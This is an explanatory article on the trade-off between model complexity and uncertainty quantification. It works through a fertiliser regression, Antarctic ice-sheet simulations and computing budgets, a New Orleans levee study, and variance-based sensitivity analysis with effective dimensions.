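# Model complexity and the ability to quantify uncertainty in machine-learning and AI models

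## What it means to quantify a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification means stating how far a model's output may be from the truth, usually as a probability distribution or an interval. A model here is any procedure that turns inputs into an output meant to match something in the world. It can be a line through five points, a simulation of the Antarctic ice sheet, or a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer sets by fitting them to examples.

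Quantifying a model's uncertainty usually gets harder as the model becomes more complex. Each run takes more computing, more numbers inside the model could be wrong, and people find it harder to tell which assumptions an answer rests on. Modellers therefore often have to choose between a more complex model and a better account of its errors. How strict that choice is depends a good deal on what "complex" and "uncertainty" mean.

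### A straight line through five points

Suppose a farmer spreads 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of fertiliser on five plots and harvests 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 tonnes. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses:

yield = 2.1 + 1.3 × fertiliser

The model has two parameters, the intercept 2.1 and the slope 1.3. Its misses on the five plots are −0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.7 and −0.6 tonnes. Their squares add up to 1.10. Dividing by 3 (five observations less two parameters) and taking the square root gives a typical miss, s, of 0.61 tonnes. The standard errors, which are calculated from s, measure how much each parameter would vary if the farmer repeated the trial. The standard error is 0.19 for the slope and 0.64 for the intercept.

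What will a sixth plot yield with 6 units? The line gives 9.9 tonnes. For the interval around that number, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the standard formula, which for a single input comes to

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here n is the number of plots, x the new dose, x̄ the average dose (3), and S the sum of squared distances of the doses from that average (10). The multiplier t is 2.35, from a statistical table, for a 90% interval with three degrees of freedom. The result is 9.9 ± 2.1 tonnes, or roughly 7.8 to 12.0.

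The 1 under the root represents the scatter of individual harvests, which would remain even if the farmer knew the line exactly. The other two terms represent uncertainty about the line. Scatter alone would give ±1.4 and uncertainty about the line ±1.5. Together they give ±2.1 rather than ±2.9, because the combined width is the square root of the sum of their squares. Gruber and colleagues warn that even in a model this simple, nobody can divide the interval into one part for randomness and one for ignorance.

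All of this takes a few minutes by hand because a formula exists. Large simulations and neural networks generally have no such formula.

### Where uncertainty gets in

The farmer's interval covers random variation in the outcome and error in the parameters, but not uncertainty about the form of the model or the quality of the inputs.

The interval around a forecast depends on the form chosen for the model. At 20 units of fertiliser, the straight line predicts 28.1 ± 7.8 tonnes, while a parabola fitted to the same five plots predicts −33 ± 107. Neither is a sensible forecast of a harvest, but the parabola's interval is at least wide enough to show that its forecast is unreliable. The line's ±7.8 holds only if yields keep rising in a straight line, and the formula does not test that assumption. *AI for Business*, a textbook by Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), makes the same point with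 spending on luxury goods that levels off above an income of about €150,000. If the data stop there, neither the fitted line nor its interval shows the levelling.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a neural network can take almost any form, so uncertainty about the form nearly disappears, while uncertainty about the fitted weights tends to be high, especially when data are sparse. Gruber and colleagues disagree that uncertainty about the form nearly disappears, because a model's flexibility cannot make up for unrecorded or badly measured inputs.

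An unrecorded input usually makes the outcome look more random than it is, but in particular cases it can make the outcome look less random. If harvests vary more on sand than on clay and the farmer did not record the soil type, a single interval for all plots will be too wide for clay and too narrow for sand.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers sort these sources into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to variation that the available inputs cannot predict. Epistemic uncertainty is due to not knowing something, such as the right parameters or the right form of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but checking a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

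The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs. A die roll is usually treated as pure chance, yet someone who measured the die's position, spin and speed precisely enough could in principle predict the number. Similarly, two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. Some aleatoric uncertainty then disappears, but epistemic uncertainty grows because the larger model needs more data to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also divides aleatoric uncertainty into noise that a given model cannot resolve but another might, and randomness built into the underlying theory.

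Error from a wrong model form is hard to classify. A straight line fitted to curved data will leave some error no matter how much data there is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe one school that calls this error aleatoric because the chosen class of models can never remove it, and another that calls it epistemic because a better class would.

Epistemic uncertainty cannot always be reduced by collecting more data of the same kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric survives any amount of data of the kind the model meets in use, but vanishes after one observation of another kind. For example, if a thermometer has an unknown constant offset, a million readings from it will not reveal the offset, but one comparison with a trusted instrument will.

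### Posteriors and ensembles

One way to express epistemic uncertainty is to replace single parameter values with a distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution representing what is known about the parameters before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under each parameter setting. Rescaling the result to total 1 gives the posterior. A prediction is then the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by the posterior.

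Different posteriors can give the same average. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a 50% probability of heads, and only the width of the posterior distinguishes them.

The posterior is easy to compute for a line with two parameters, but an exact calculation is infeasible for a network with billions of weights. Researchers instead approximate the posterior or use an ensemble, which is a set of several runs or trained models. The differences among the members, called the spread, serve as a measure of uncertainty, but they don't reflect any error that all the members share.

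Ensembles also provide a common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy (a measure of how undecided a distribution is) of the members' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' own predictions, and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between members, counts as epistemic. If two networks both estimate a 50% chance that a picture shows a cat, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one estimates 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50%, but all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

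Kirchhof and colleagues describe a rival school that measures epistemic uncertainty by how many candidate models remain. By that measure, it would be near zero with only two models left. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A figure for "epistemic uncertainty" therefore means little without its formula, and even with the formula, it may measure much the same thing as the aleatoric figure.

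### Calibration, coverage and log loss

The basic test of uncertainty stated as probabilities is calibration, the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a weather version of an example from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026), half of all mornings are cloudy and half are clear, and rain follows 90% of the cloudy ones and 10% of the clear ones. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of all days, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

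Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A 90% forecast of rain has a loss of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the loss is infinite. Log loss is a "proper" score, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines as one whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Moving a forecast away from the true probability therefore cannot improve the score on average.

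Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split log loss into miscalibration, information the forecaster threw away, and uncertainty that remains even with full use of the inputs. Here is that split for three forecasters facing the same mornings:

| Chance of rain stated (cloudy / clear) | Log loss | Miscalibration | Lost information | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
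| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.409 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 |

If the forecasters in the last two rows had to answer yes or no, both would be right on 90% of days. Their log losses still differ because one of them is overconfident. This can easily be corrected afterwards by replacing every 98% with 90% and every 2% with 10%. No such relabelling helps the forecaster who always announces 50%, because that forecast doesn't depend on the clouds. The values in the last column could also fall, but only with better inputs, such as barometer readings.

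For intervals and sets, the corresponding test is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside. An overall figure can mislead here as well. If the intervals contain the true value in all of the easy 80% of cases but only half of the hard 20%, overall coverage is 90%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this average, which they call marginal coverage, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each kind of input separately. A patient with an unusual disease needs conditional coverage, because marginal coverage can be high even if the intervals often miss the true value for that disease.

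### Measuring an uncertainty and shrinking it

Quantifying an uncertainty means stating it correctly given present knowledge, while reducing it requires learning something new. The farmer's ±2.1 at 6 units is a quantification. If the farmer sowed fifty plots instead of five, ten at each dose, and found the same scatter, the interval would narrow to about ±1.1. More plots of the same kind could never bring it below about ±1.0, which is the uncertainty due to scatter alone.

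Complexity affects both how large a model's uncertainty is and, separately, whether anyone can measure it. At 6 units the parabola predicts 8.4 ± 3.3 tonnes. It fits the five harvests more closely than the line does, but its extra parameter makes the interval more than 50% wider. The farmer can still compute that interval in minutes, so the larger uncertainty is no harder to measure. The line's interval is narrower partly because the line rests on stronger assumptions, so a narrow interval is weak evidence that a model is good.

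A large simulation can be close to the truth even though nobody can say how close. According to *Mind the hubris* (2022), each uncertain parameter adds to the combinations that modellers would have to try, which tends to make honest estimates more uncertain, and the most detailed models often take too much computation to explore at all. Estimates from an unexplored model can then look far more precise than they are.

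### What "complex" can mean

The number of parameters is the usual measure of complexity for neural networks. People who build simulations more often use run time (the computing time for one run) or resolution (the fineness of the grid and time step). Another measure is the number of assumptions a model makes. These measures often rise together, but not always.

*Why simpler computer simulation models can be epistemically better for informing decisions* (Helgeson, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2019) compares models used to study the Antarctic ice sheet. One of them, PSU3D, represents the ice on a 10-kilometre grid and needs about 25,000 minutes of processor time to simulate 240,000 years. The Community Earth System Model has a coarser grid of 110 kilometres but needs about 2 billion minutes, or about 3,800 years, for the same span. It is 80,000 times slower because it computes the atmosphere,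 ocean, land and sea ice of the whole planet.

A model's number of parameters and its run time can also vary independently. A neural network that applies the same layer ten times has the weights of one layer but roughly the run time of ten. In a simulation, the number of parameters is often ill defined, as Helgeson and colleagues note, because modellers may fix a quantity in one study and vary it in the next, which hardly affects run time.

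Counting assumptions instead of parameters can even reverse which model looks more complex. The farmer's line has two parameters, but Verbeke and colleagues list seven assumptions behind an interval of that type, including that the relationship is linear, the scatter is equally large everywhere and the errors follow a normal distribution. A network with a million weights assumes far less about the shape of the relationship.

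### Three claims in one trade-off

The supposed trade-off between complexity and uncertainty quantification bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Helgeson and colleagues argue that complexity makes uncertainty harder to quantify because it increases run time. Exploring a simulation's uncertainty means running it many times with different inputs, and computing resources are finite, so slower models get fewer runs. They see a trade-off between a model's realism and how extensively its uncertainty can be quantified. Their argument does not imply that a slower model is less accurate.

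The accuracy claim is that quantifying uncertainty can make predictions worse. The method might distort the fit or use computing that could have gone into a better model. Accuracy and calibration can conflict even without a special method. Berta and colleagues found that a classifier's calibration and its discrimination, or ability to tell the classes apart, peak at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss gives the best of neither. They lowered the total loss by training for discrimination alone and correcting the calibration afterwards, which suggests that, at least in this case, the conflict came largely from the training procedure.

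One claim is that uncertainty quantification has to compete with resolution and with interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow what a model assumes and why it gives its output. It competes with resolution because the same processor-hours can go to a finer grid or to more runs. The conflict with interpretability is less straightforward. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) describes complexity as harming both interpretability and uncertainty quantification: it makes results harder to interpret and increases the computation required, which limits how much uncertainty modellers can explore. On that account, a smaller model helps with both. The two goals conflict when the method for quantifying uncertainty itself adds complexity, as when an analyst replaces one readable decision tree with the average of a hundred to get a spread.

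## Run time and the number of runs a computing budget allows

Helgeson and colleagues base their run-time argument on four premises: decisions about climate risk need some account of uncertainty, exploring uncertainty takes many runs, computing budgets are finite, and more realistic models run more slowly.

Programmers can speed up inefficient code without making the model less realistic, so the argument applies fully only to code that is already efficient. Emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of a slow model, also reduce the need for new runs, although building an emulator requires runs too.

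### Four models on two budgets

The arithmetic is one division:

number of runs = computing budget / run time

Helgeson and colleagues apply it to PSU3D, the Community Earth System Model (CESM) and two much simpler models, DAIS and BRICK. DAIS treats the Antarctic ice sheet as half a spheroid of ice on a shallow cone of land. BRICK combines a slightly larger version of DAIS with equally simple models of global temperature, ocean expansion and the world's other ice. A run here is a simulation of the past 240,000 years, long enough to compare the model with evidence from earlier warm periods.

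The smaller budget, 240 processor-hours, is ten days on one processor. The larger one, 400,000 processor-hours, was a routine allocation for research funded by the US National Science Foundation in 2019. It would take one processor 46 years to use, or a thousand processors a little over two weeks.

| Model | Minutes per run | Runs on 240 processor-hours | Runs on 400,000 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
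| DAIS | 0.001 | 14.4 million | 24 billion |
| BRICK | 0.1 | 144,000 | 240 million |
| PSU3D | 25,000 | 0.6 | 960 |
| CESM | 2 billion | 0.000007 | 0.012 |

Projecting future climate takes less computing time than simulating the distant past, because run time is roughly proportional to the number of simulated years. A one-century projection with CESM would take about 14,000 processor-hours, so the larger budget would allow 28 of them. But modellers could not use evidence from earlier warm periods to choose the parameter values for those projections.

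### Three ways of fitting the parameters

Hand tuning takes the fewest runs, very roughly under a hundred. Modellers adjust parameters one at a time, often judge different parameters against different observations, and stop when they have one set of parameter values that works well. Developers of large climate models generally work this way. They end up with a best guess but little idea of which other sets of values would have worked as well.

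Precalibration tests more parameter settings, spread across the full range of each parameter. Published studies have used 250, 1,000 and 2,000 settings. The modeller keeps as plausible the settings that roughly reproduce past observations and discards the rest. Projections from the plausible settings give a range of possible futures but don't show which are more likely.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates the posterior with tens of thousands to millions of model runs. In its most common form, the computer starts from one parameter setting, proposes a small random change and runs the model again. It multiplies the prior probability of the new setting by the probability of the observations under that setting, then compares the result with the same product for the old setting. If the new product is higher, the chain moves to the new setting. If it is lower, say a third as high, the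 chain moves with a probability of one third and otherwise stays where it is. After enough steps, the share of steps spent in any region of settings is close to that region's posterior probability. Projections from a sample of these settings therefore form a probability distribution.

For about ten parameters, Helgeson and colleagues judge that the smaller budget is enough for MCMC with DAIS and precalibration with BRICK. It does not allow even one run of PSU3D or CESM. The larger budget is enough for MCMC with BRICK and borderline for precalibration with PSU3D, but a single run of CESM would still take 83 times that budget.

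### How other uncertainties multiply the runs

Parameters are only one source of uncertainty. Nobody knows future emissions, so modellers typically repeat their projections for three to five scenarios. They may also need to vary the starting conditions. If they test another model structure, they have to repeat the fitting as well as the projections. These numbers multiply, so a full set of projections with 3,000 parameter settings, four emissions scenarios, ten starting states and two model structures takes 240,000 runs.

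In *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections*, Wong and Keller (2017) combined three emissions scenarios, three assumptions about rapid Antarctic ice loss and two about storm surges. The resulting 18 scenarios had 12,586 ensemble members each, for a total of about 227,000 projections of flood risk in New Orleans. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, because experts do not agree on any.

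A parameter describing extreme storm surges contributed most to the uncertainty in flood risk. It had to be estimated from 36 full years of readings at one tide gauge. More computing would not have lengthened that record, but it did make it possible to find out that the record contributed more to the uncertainty than the ice did.

### The New Orleans levee

Helgeson and colleagues take their main example from *Impacts of Antarctic fast dynamics on sea-level projections and coastal flood defense* (Wong, Bakker and Keller, 2016), which looked for the most economical height for one of the city's levee rings. Raising the ring further would cost more than the flood damage it would prevent.

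Sea-level projections depend on whether warming can make Antarctic ice shelves and cliffs break up quickly. Wong and colleagues added these "fast dynamics" to BRICK with two parameters, a temperature that triggers the break-up and a rate of ice loss. They fitted the Antarctic part of the model with four chains of 500,000 steps each, running it once per step. At PSU3D's 25,000 minutes per run, two million runs would take one processor about 95,000 years.

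Under a high-emissions scenario, the best choice without fast ice loss was to raise the levee by 1.4 metres, which left an annual chance of flooding of about 8 in 10,000. If fast ice loss happens, the chance for the same levee is about 13 in 10,000, which adds $175 million to the expected damage by 2100. Raising the levee by 1.65 metres would bring the chance back to about 8 in 10,000 and save the city an expected $53 million after paying for the extra 25 centimetres.

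That saving is about 1% or less of the $5 billion to $30 billion of property that the study assumed was behind the levee. With moderate emissions, the extra height fell to 3 centimetres and the saving to $2.1 million. The study left out storm surges and every kind of levee failure except overtopping, and Wong and colleagues warn against using it for real decisions. The study illustrates how a small change in a probability can affect a decision, but its dollar figures are not reliable estimates for New Orleans.

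### Why rare outcomes suffer most

In the levee study, the annual chance of flooding is

p = p₀ × e^(−α(h − s))

where p₀ is the chance with the present levee and sea level, h the added height, s the rise in sea level, and α about 2.6 per metre. Each extra 10 centimetres of sea therefore raises the chance by 30%, and an extra metre multiplies it by 13.5.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an extra metre of rise, which would make flooding 13.5 times as likely, and a 90% chance of no extra rise. The overall chance of flooding is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13.5 = 2.25 times what it would be without the extra metre, and the unlikely case accounts for 60% of it. If a modeller had computing time for only twenty runs, there would be a 12% chance that none of them included the extra metre, in which case the estimate would be less than half the correct value.

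A hundred runs are enough to estimate an average with a standard error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 runs if you simply count how often the outcome occurs. The larger budget allows 960 runs of PSU3D, and there is a 38% chance that none of them would produce such an outcome. In Penn State's *simpler models may be better determining some climate risk*, Klaus Keller, one of Helgeson's co-authors, prefers a simple model that quantifies risks to a complex one that makes "decision-relevant outcomes" difficult to sample.

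### Knowledge or convenience

Helgeson and colleagues argue that a faster model lets researchers find out more when the computing budget is fixed, because they can run it more times. If the number of runs is fixed instead, at a million for example, a faster model only saves time.

They point out that older arguments for simplicity can be read in the same two ways. The Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing statistical models, rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty matters less as data accumulate, so one could equally say that the advantage of a simpler model is that it needs less data.

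The reply is stronger when comparing DAIS with BRICK than when comparing either with CESM. With 400,000 processor-hours, researchers can use MCMC on both DAIS and BRICK, so the difference in run time mostly affects how long they wait. One run of CESM over the same 240,000 years takes 33 million processor-hours, and a group that cannot get that much computing time will not learn what the run would have shown.

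### Faster computers, parallel runs and mixed models

Faster processors make little difference to the number of runs a budget allows. According to Helgeson and colleagues, processors differ in speed by a factor of about two, while model run times differ by factors of tens to trillions. The larger budget would have to double more than sixteen times to give CESM the 1,000 runs of a typical precalibration. Modellers have also tended to use new computing power to build more complex models.

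Parallel computing can shorten run time, but extra processors do little for a single chain of ordinary MCMC because each step depends on the one before. Lee, Haran and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Particle-Based Approach for Calibrating a 3-D Model*, fitted eleven parameters of PSU3D with a method that spreads the work over about 2,000 processors. It starts with 2,015 parameter settings drawn from the prior and brings in the observations gradually. At each stage, it drops settings that fit badly, copies those that fit well, and moves every copy a few MCMC steps to spread them out again. Lee and colleagues estimate that ordinary MCMC would have taken 2.9 years and that their method was roughly 3,000 times faster.

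Most of that gain came from working in parallel. In a test on a toy model, the method needed 40 rounds of 2,000 parallel runs, or 80,000 runs in all, while MCMC needed 100,000 runs in sequence. Lee and colleagues also had to cut PSU3D's run time to 10 to 15 minutes per set of simulations, so they used an 80-kilometre grid, coarser than the 10 to 40 kilometres of earlier studies. They report reasonable agreement with finer grids in limited tests, and warn that the method may not suit models that take longer than 15 minutes or have more than 20 uncertain parameters.

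The extra runs changed the result considerably. The 99th percentile of Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2300 was 6.5 metres with three parameters free and eight fixed, and 13.1 metres with all eleven free. The three-parameter version also relied on an emulator, which may explain part of the difference. But the lower figure left out existing uncertainty about the eight fixed parameters, because fixing them did not make their values better known. The higher figure also depends on the prior. When Lee and colleagues let ice cliffs retreat by up to 600 kilometres a year instead of 12, the top of the 95% interval for 2300 rose from 12.4 to 21.0 metres.

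Modellers can also combine a slow model with fast ones:

average of slow model ≈ average of fast model over many runs + average of (slow − fast) over a few runs

If the two models respond similarly to the same inputs, the difference between them varies little, and a few runs are enough to estimate it. Aretz, Gunzburger and colleagues (2024), in *Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification for Ice Sheet Simulations*, used this approach with 13 models of the Greenland ice sheet, the slowest of which takes 65 processor-hours per run. Estimating the average ice loss by 2050 to within the equivalent of 1 millimetre of sea level needed 381 processor-days with the slowest model alone. The best combination of models needed 4.2 processor-days and ran the slowest model only once. Replacing the slowest model with one of five faster simulations would have shifted the average by 14% to 77%.

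The 4.2 days do not include the pilot runs that Aretz and colleagues used to measure how closely the models agree. Judging by the run times they list, the pilot runs took about 125 processor-days. Modellers who already have such runs from earlier testing can save as much as the study suggests, but for anyone without them the saving is closer to threefold. Aretz and colleagues also estimated only an average. Fast models that match the slow one well on average may match it less closely in the extreme cases that matter for a levee.

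Some uncertainties would remain even with unlimited computing. Grüne-Yanoff's *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making* discusses a simulation of a smallpox attack on Portland, Oregon, with 1.5 million simulated residents. Its builders had census data on the residents but no data on how close people come to each other inside a building, so they made what they called "reasonable guesses". The results also depended heavily on whether infectious people stay at home. Modelers can use more runs to work out what follows from each assumption, but not to find out which assumption is right, and Grüne-Yanoff argues that giving each one a precise probability would be false precision.

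### When the simple model leaves out the process that matters

Running a simple model a million times explores only the processes it contains. If fast ice loss is real, even a careful analysis with a version of BRICK that omits it leads to a levee 25 centimetres too low. When Wong and colleagues switched off fast ice loss, their MCMC fitting failed to converge, which they took as evidence that the model lacked important physics. There would be no such warning if the missing process had left no trace in the observations.

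Modellers often need complex models to identify what simple ones should include. Wong and colleagues, for example, centred their range for the rate of fast ice loss on an estimate from the complex model PSU3D. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* similarly argues that new insights often come from many assumptions interacting in a large model, while smaller models are better for checking whether those insights hold across many scenarios.

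A simplified version of a process can be very inaccurate. BRICK has one trigger temperature for the whole ice sheet, and Wong and colleagues think the model probably starts the collapse too late and makes it too slow. With high emissions, their 5–95% range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was 24 to 80 centimetres, whereas the highest set of PSU3D runs gave 114 ± 36 centimetres. PSU3D, which takes longer to run, may also be wrong, because other glaciologists have questioned whether ice cliffs collapse the way they do in that model.

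## Covering every uncertain input of a large simulation

Adding a missing process to a simulation usually adds uncertain inputs, such as a trigger temperature or a rate of ice loss. Modellers cannot try every combination of their values. *Mind the hubris* calculates that a grid with ten values per input, in steps of 0.1, needs a hundred points for two inputs and 10^k for k inputs. Modellers can avoid the grid by drawing every input at random from its distribution before each run. The standard error of the average output then depends on the number of runs and how much the output varies, not on the number of inputs. A thousand runs can therefore estimate the average about as well with 900 inputs as with two, provided the output varies equally in both cases and modellers can specify a distribution for each input. Finding out which inputs cause the variation takes many more runs.

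### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because it can be split into parts that add up. Take a model with two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

The variance of y is 3. One third comes from x₁ alone, one third from x₂ alone, and one third from their interaction, the product x₁x₂.

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of that input and nothing else. The total-order index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except that one. For x₁ they are

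S₁ = V[E(y | x₁)] / V(y) = 1/3

T₁ = E[V(y | x₂)] / V(y) = 2/3

where E is an average, V a variance, and the bar means "given". The total-order index is larger because it includes the interaction. An input with a total-order index near zero hardly affects the output, even in combination with others.

Varying one input at a time would miss the interaction. If a modeller holds x₂ at 0 while varying x₁, their product is always 0, and the same is true when x₁ is held at 0 while x₂ varies. The two experiments account for a variance of 2 out of a total of 3, so they miss a third of the uncertainty.

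### What the full division costs

A model with k inputs has 2^k − 1 terms in its decomposition, one for each combination of inputs, so modellers usually estimate only the first-order and total-order indices. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for doing this. The computer draws two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one model run per row. For each input, it then copies table A and replaces that input's column with the one from B.

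Each run in the new table differs from the matching run in A in only one input. Half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance due to that input and all its interactions. In the example, replacing x₁ with a new value x₁′ changes y by (x₁′ − x₁)(1 + x₂). The average square of this change is 4, and dividing half of that by the total variance of 3 gives T₁ = 2/3. The new table shares only that input with B, and comparing their outputs gives the input's first-order index. The k + 2 tables take N(k + 2) runs in all.

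| Uncertain inputs | Terms in the full decomposition | Runs for first- and total-order indices, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,000 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 52,000 |
| 111 | 2.6 × 10^33 | 113,000 |
| 900 | 8.5 × 10^270 | 902,000 |

Two widely used models of rivers and soils, SWAT and MESH, have 50 and 111 inputs. At one hour per run, the 902,000 runs in the last row would take a single processor 103 years.

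Gradients take far less computation. A gradient lists how steeply the output changes with each input at one point. Reverse-mode differentiation, which is used to train neural networks, works backwards through a program's arithmetic. It finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs, whether there are ten inputs or a million. But the slopes hold only near that point. In the example, the slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is 1 at the centre, 3 where x₂ is 2, and 0 where x₂ is −1. A modeller who looked only at that last point would conclude that x₁ doesn't matter. Reverse-mode differentiation also works badly for programs with abrupt switches, such as a rule that closes schools once hospital admissions pass a threshold.

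### Effective dimensions

Many inputs have almost no effect, so the number of inputs can exaggerate a model's complexity. In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) instead use two measures of effective dimension. The effective dimension "in the truncation sense" is the number of influential inputs, meaning those with a total-order index above 0.05. The effective dimension "in the superposition sense" is the highest order of interaction needed to explain 99% of the variance. It is 1 if the inputs act separately and 2 if interactions between pairs also matter. In the example above, both measures are 2.

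The 5% threshold is a simplification. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) gives an older definition, roughly the number of inputs needed to explain nearly all of the variance. If 100 inputs each contribute 1% of the variance, the older definition gives a count of 99 for a target of 99%, while the 5% threshold gives zero.

Puy and colleagues argue that added detail usually raises both dimensions and thereby makes the output more uncertain. They measure uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their first test used 1,024 random versions of a standard function that multiplies one factor per input:

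y = product of (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ) / (1 + aᵢ)

Each xᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a small aᵢ makes that input influential. Uncertainty tended to rise with both dimensions, but the formula guarantees that an extra input increases the spread of the output. Every factor has a mean of 1, so the product's mean stays at 1 while each factor adds variance. If every aᵢ is 0, the relative uncertainty is 58% with one input, 117% with three and 409% with ten.

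Relative uncertainty can be much smaller when inputs are added than when they are multiplied. If ten independent quantities each have a relative uncertainty of 20%, their product has a relative uncertainty of 69%, but their sum has one of only 6%, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

For the larger test, which included both kinds of model, Puy and colleagues generated more than two million random functions from 13 kinds of curve, with interactions up to a randomly chosen order. Uncertainty tended to rise when they added inputs along with interactions among all of them, but not necessarily when they added inputs without the higher-order interactions. With the number of inputs fixed at 15, adding interactions alone raised uncertainty.

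Geometry alone does not establish the same result, because the uncertainty in the output depends on how the model combines its inputs. *Mind the hubris* points out that the largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.3% of it, so almost all combinations of ten inputs lie towards the corners. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* treats the growing distance from the central case as growing uncertainty. But if 100 independent inputs each take the value 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.04, even though almost every combination is far from the centre.

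### Nuclear waste, irrigation and epidemics

Puy and colleagues also tested models used in practice. One simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste repository into a surrounding buffer, then into the rock and finally into drinking water. It has ten uncertain inputs and eleven constants. The number of influential inputs rises from 1 in the waste to 2 in the buffer, 5 in the rock and 6 at the end of the chain. The interaction order rises from 1 to 2 and then to at least 4. Uncertainty grows at every stage, most between the buffer and the rock.

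They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which is easier to predict than the dose that people receive. That would make the rule easier to check, but people who live near the repository care about the dose, which is just as uncertain if the model stops at the buffer.

The irrigation model calculates how much water farmers withdraw for a wheat field. One step estimates how much water a reference crop loses to the air. There are about 50 equations for this step, and the estimates from two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues picked one of those two at random for each run, the number of influential inputs rose only from 5 to 6 and the interaction order from 2 to 3, but the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone. A small rise in effective dimensions can therefore accompany a large rise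 in uncertainty.

The epidemic models divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. The first and simplest version has no vaccination, the second adds it, and the third distinguishes between one and two doses. The interaction order is 2 in the first version, 3 in the second, and at least 4 for most outputs of the third, which also has the widest range of results. But the first two versions have almost the same output variance, even though the second has higher effective dimensions.

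### Creating uncertainty or revealing it

A model that leaves out an uncertain process in effect fixes it at some value. The irrigation model with a single equation gives a narrower range of answers because someone has chosen the equation. The epidemic model without vaccination likewise sets the vaccination rate to zero.

In the two-input example, fixing x₂ at its average of 0 reduces the model to y = x₁ and lowers its variance from 3 to 1. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed, the simplified model's 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains the true value only about 76% of the time. Letting x₂ vary again widens the interval and corrects its coverage. But fixing an input can also increase the variance, which is 9 when x₂ is fixed at 2.

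*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with one that has extra transmission parameters. Three plausible versions of the detailed model differed more from each other than their average did from the simple model. The paper concludes that the detailed model offers little benefit for setting policy. This is reasonable for policymakers who want one central forecast, but someone planning hospital beds would also want to know how much the three versions differ.

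Adding detail to a model can also make an estimate less certain. Suppose a gauge on a canal measures water withdrawals with an error of 10%. If a modeller instead calculates withdrawals by multiplying four independent factors, each with an error of 10%, the result has an error of about 20%.

Precalibration against the gauge can recover much of that lost precision. In *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model*, Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner (1980) found that small variations in the parameters of a two-variable model could produce relative variations in its output up to ten times as large. When they rejected runs that broke limits on acceptable behaviour at four points in time, the error fell and the remaining parameter values were correlated. Puy and colleagues treat inputs as independent, so their estimates do not include this kind of reduction.

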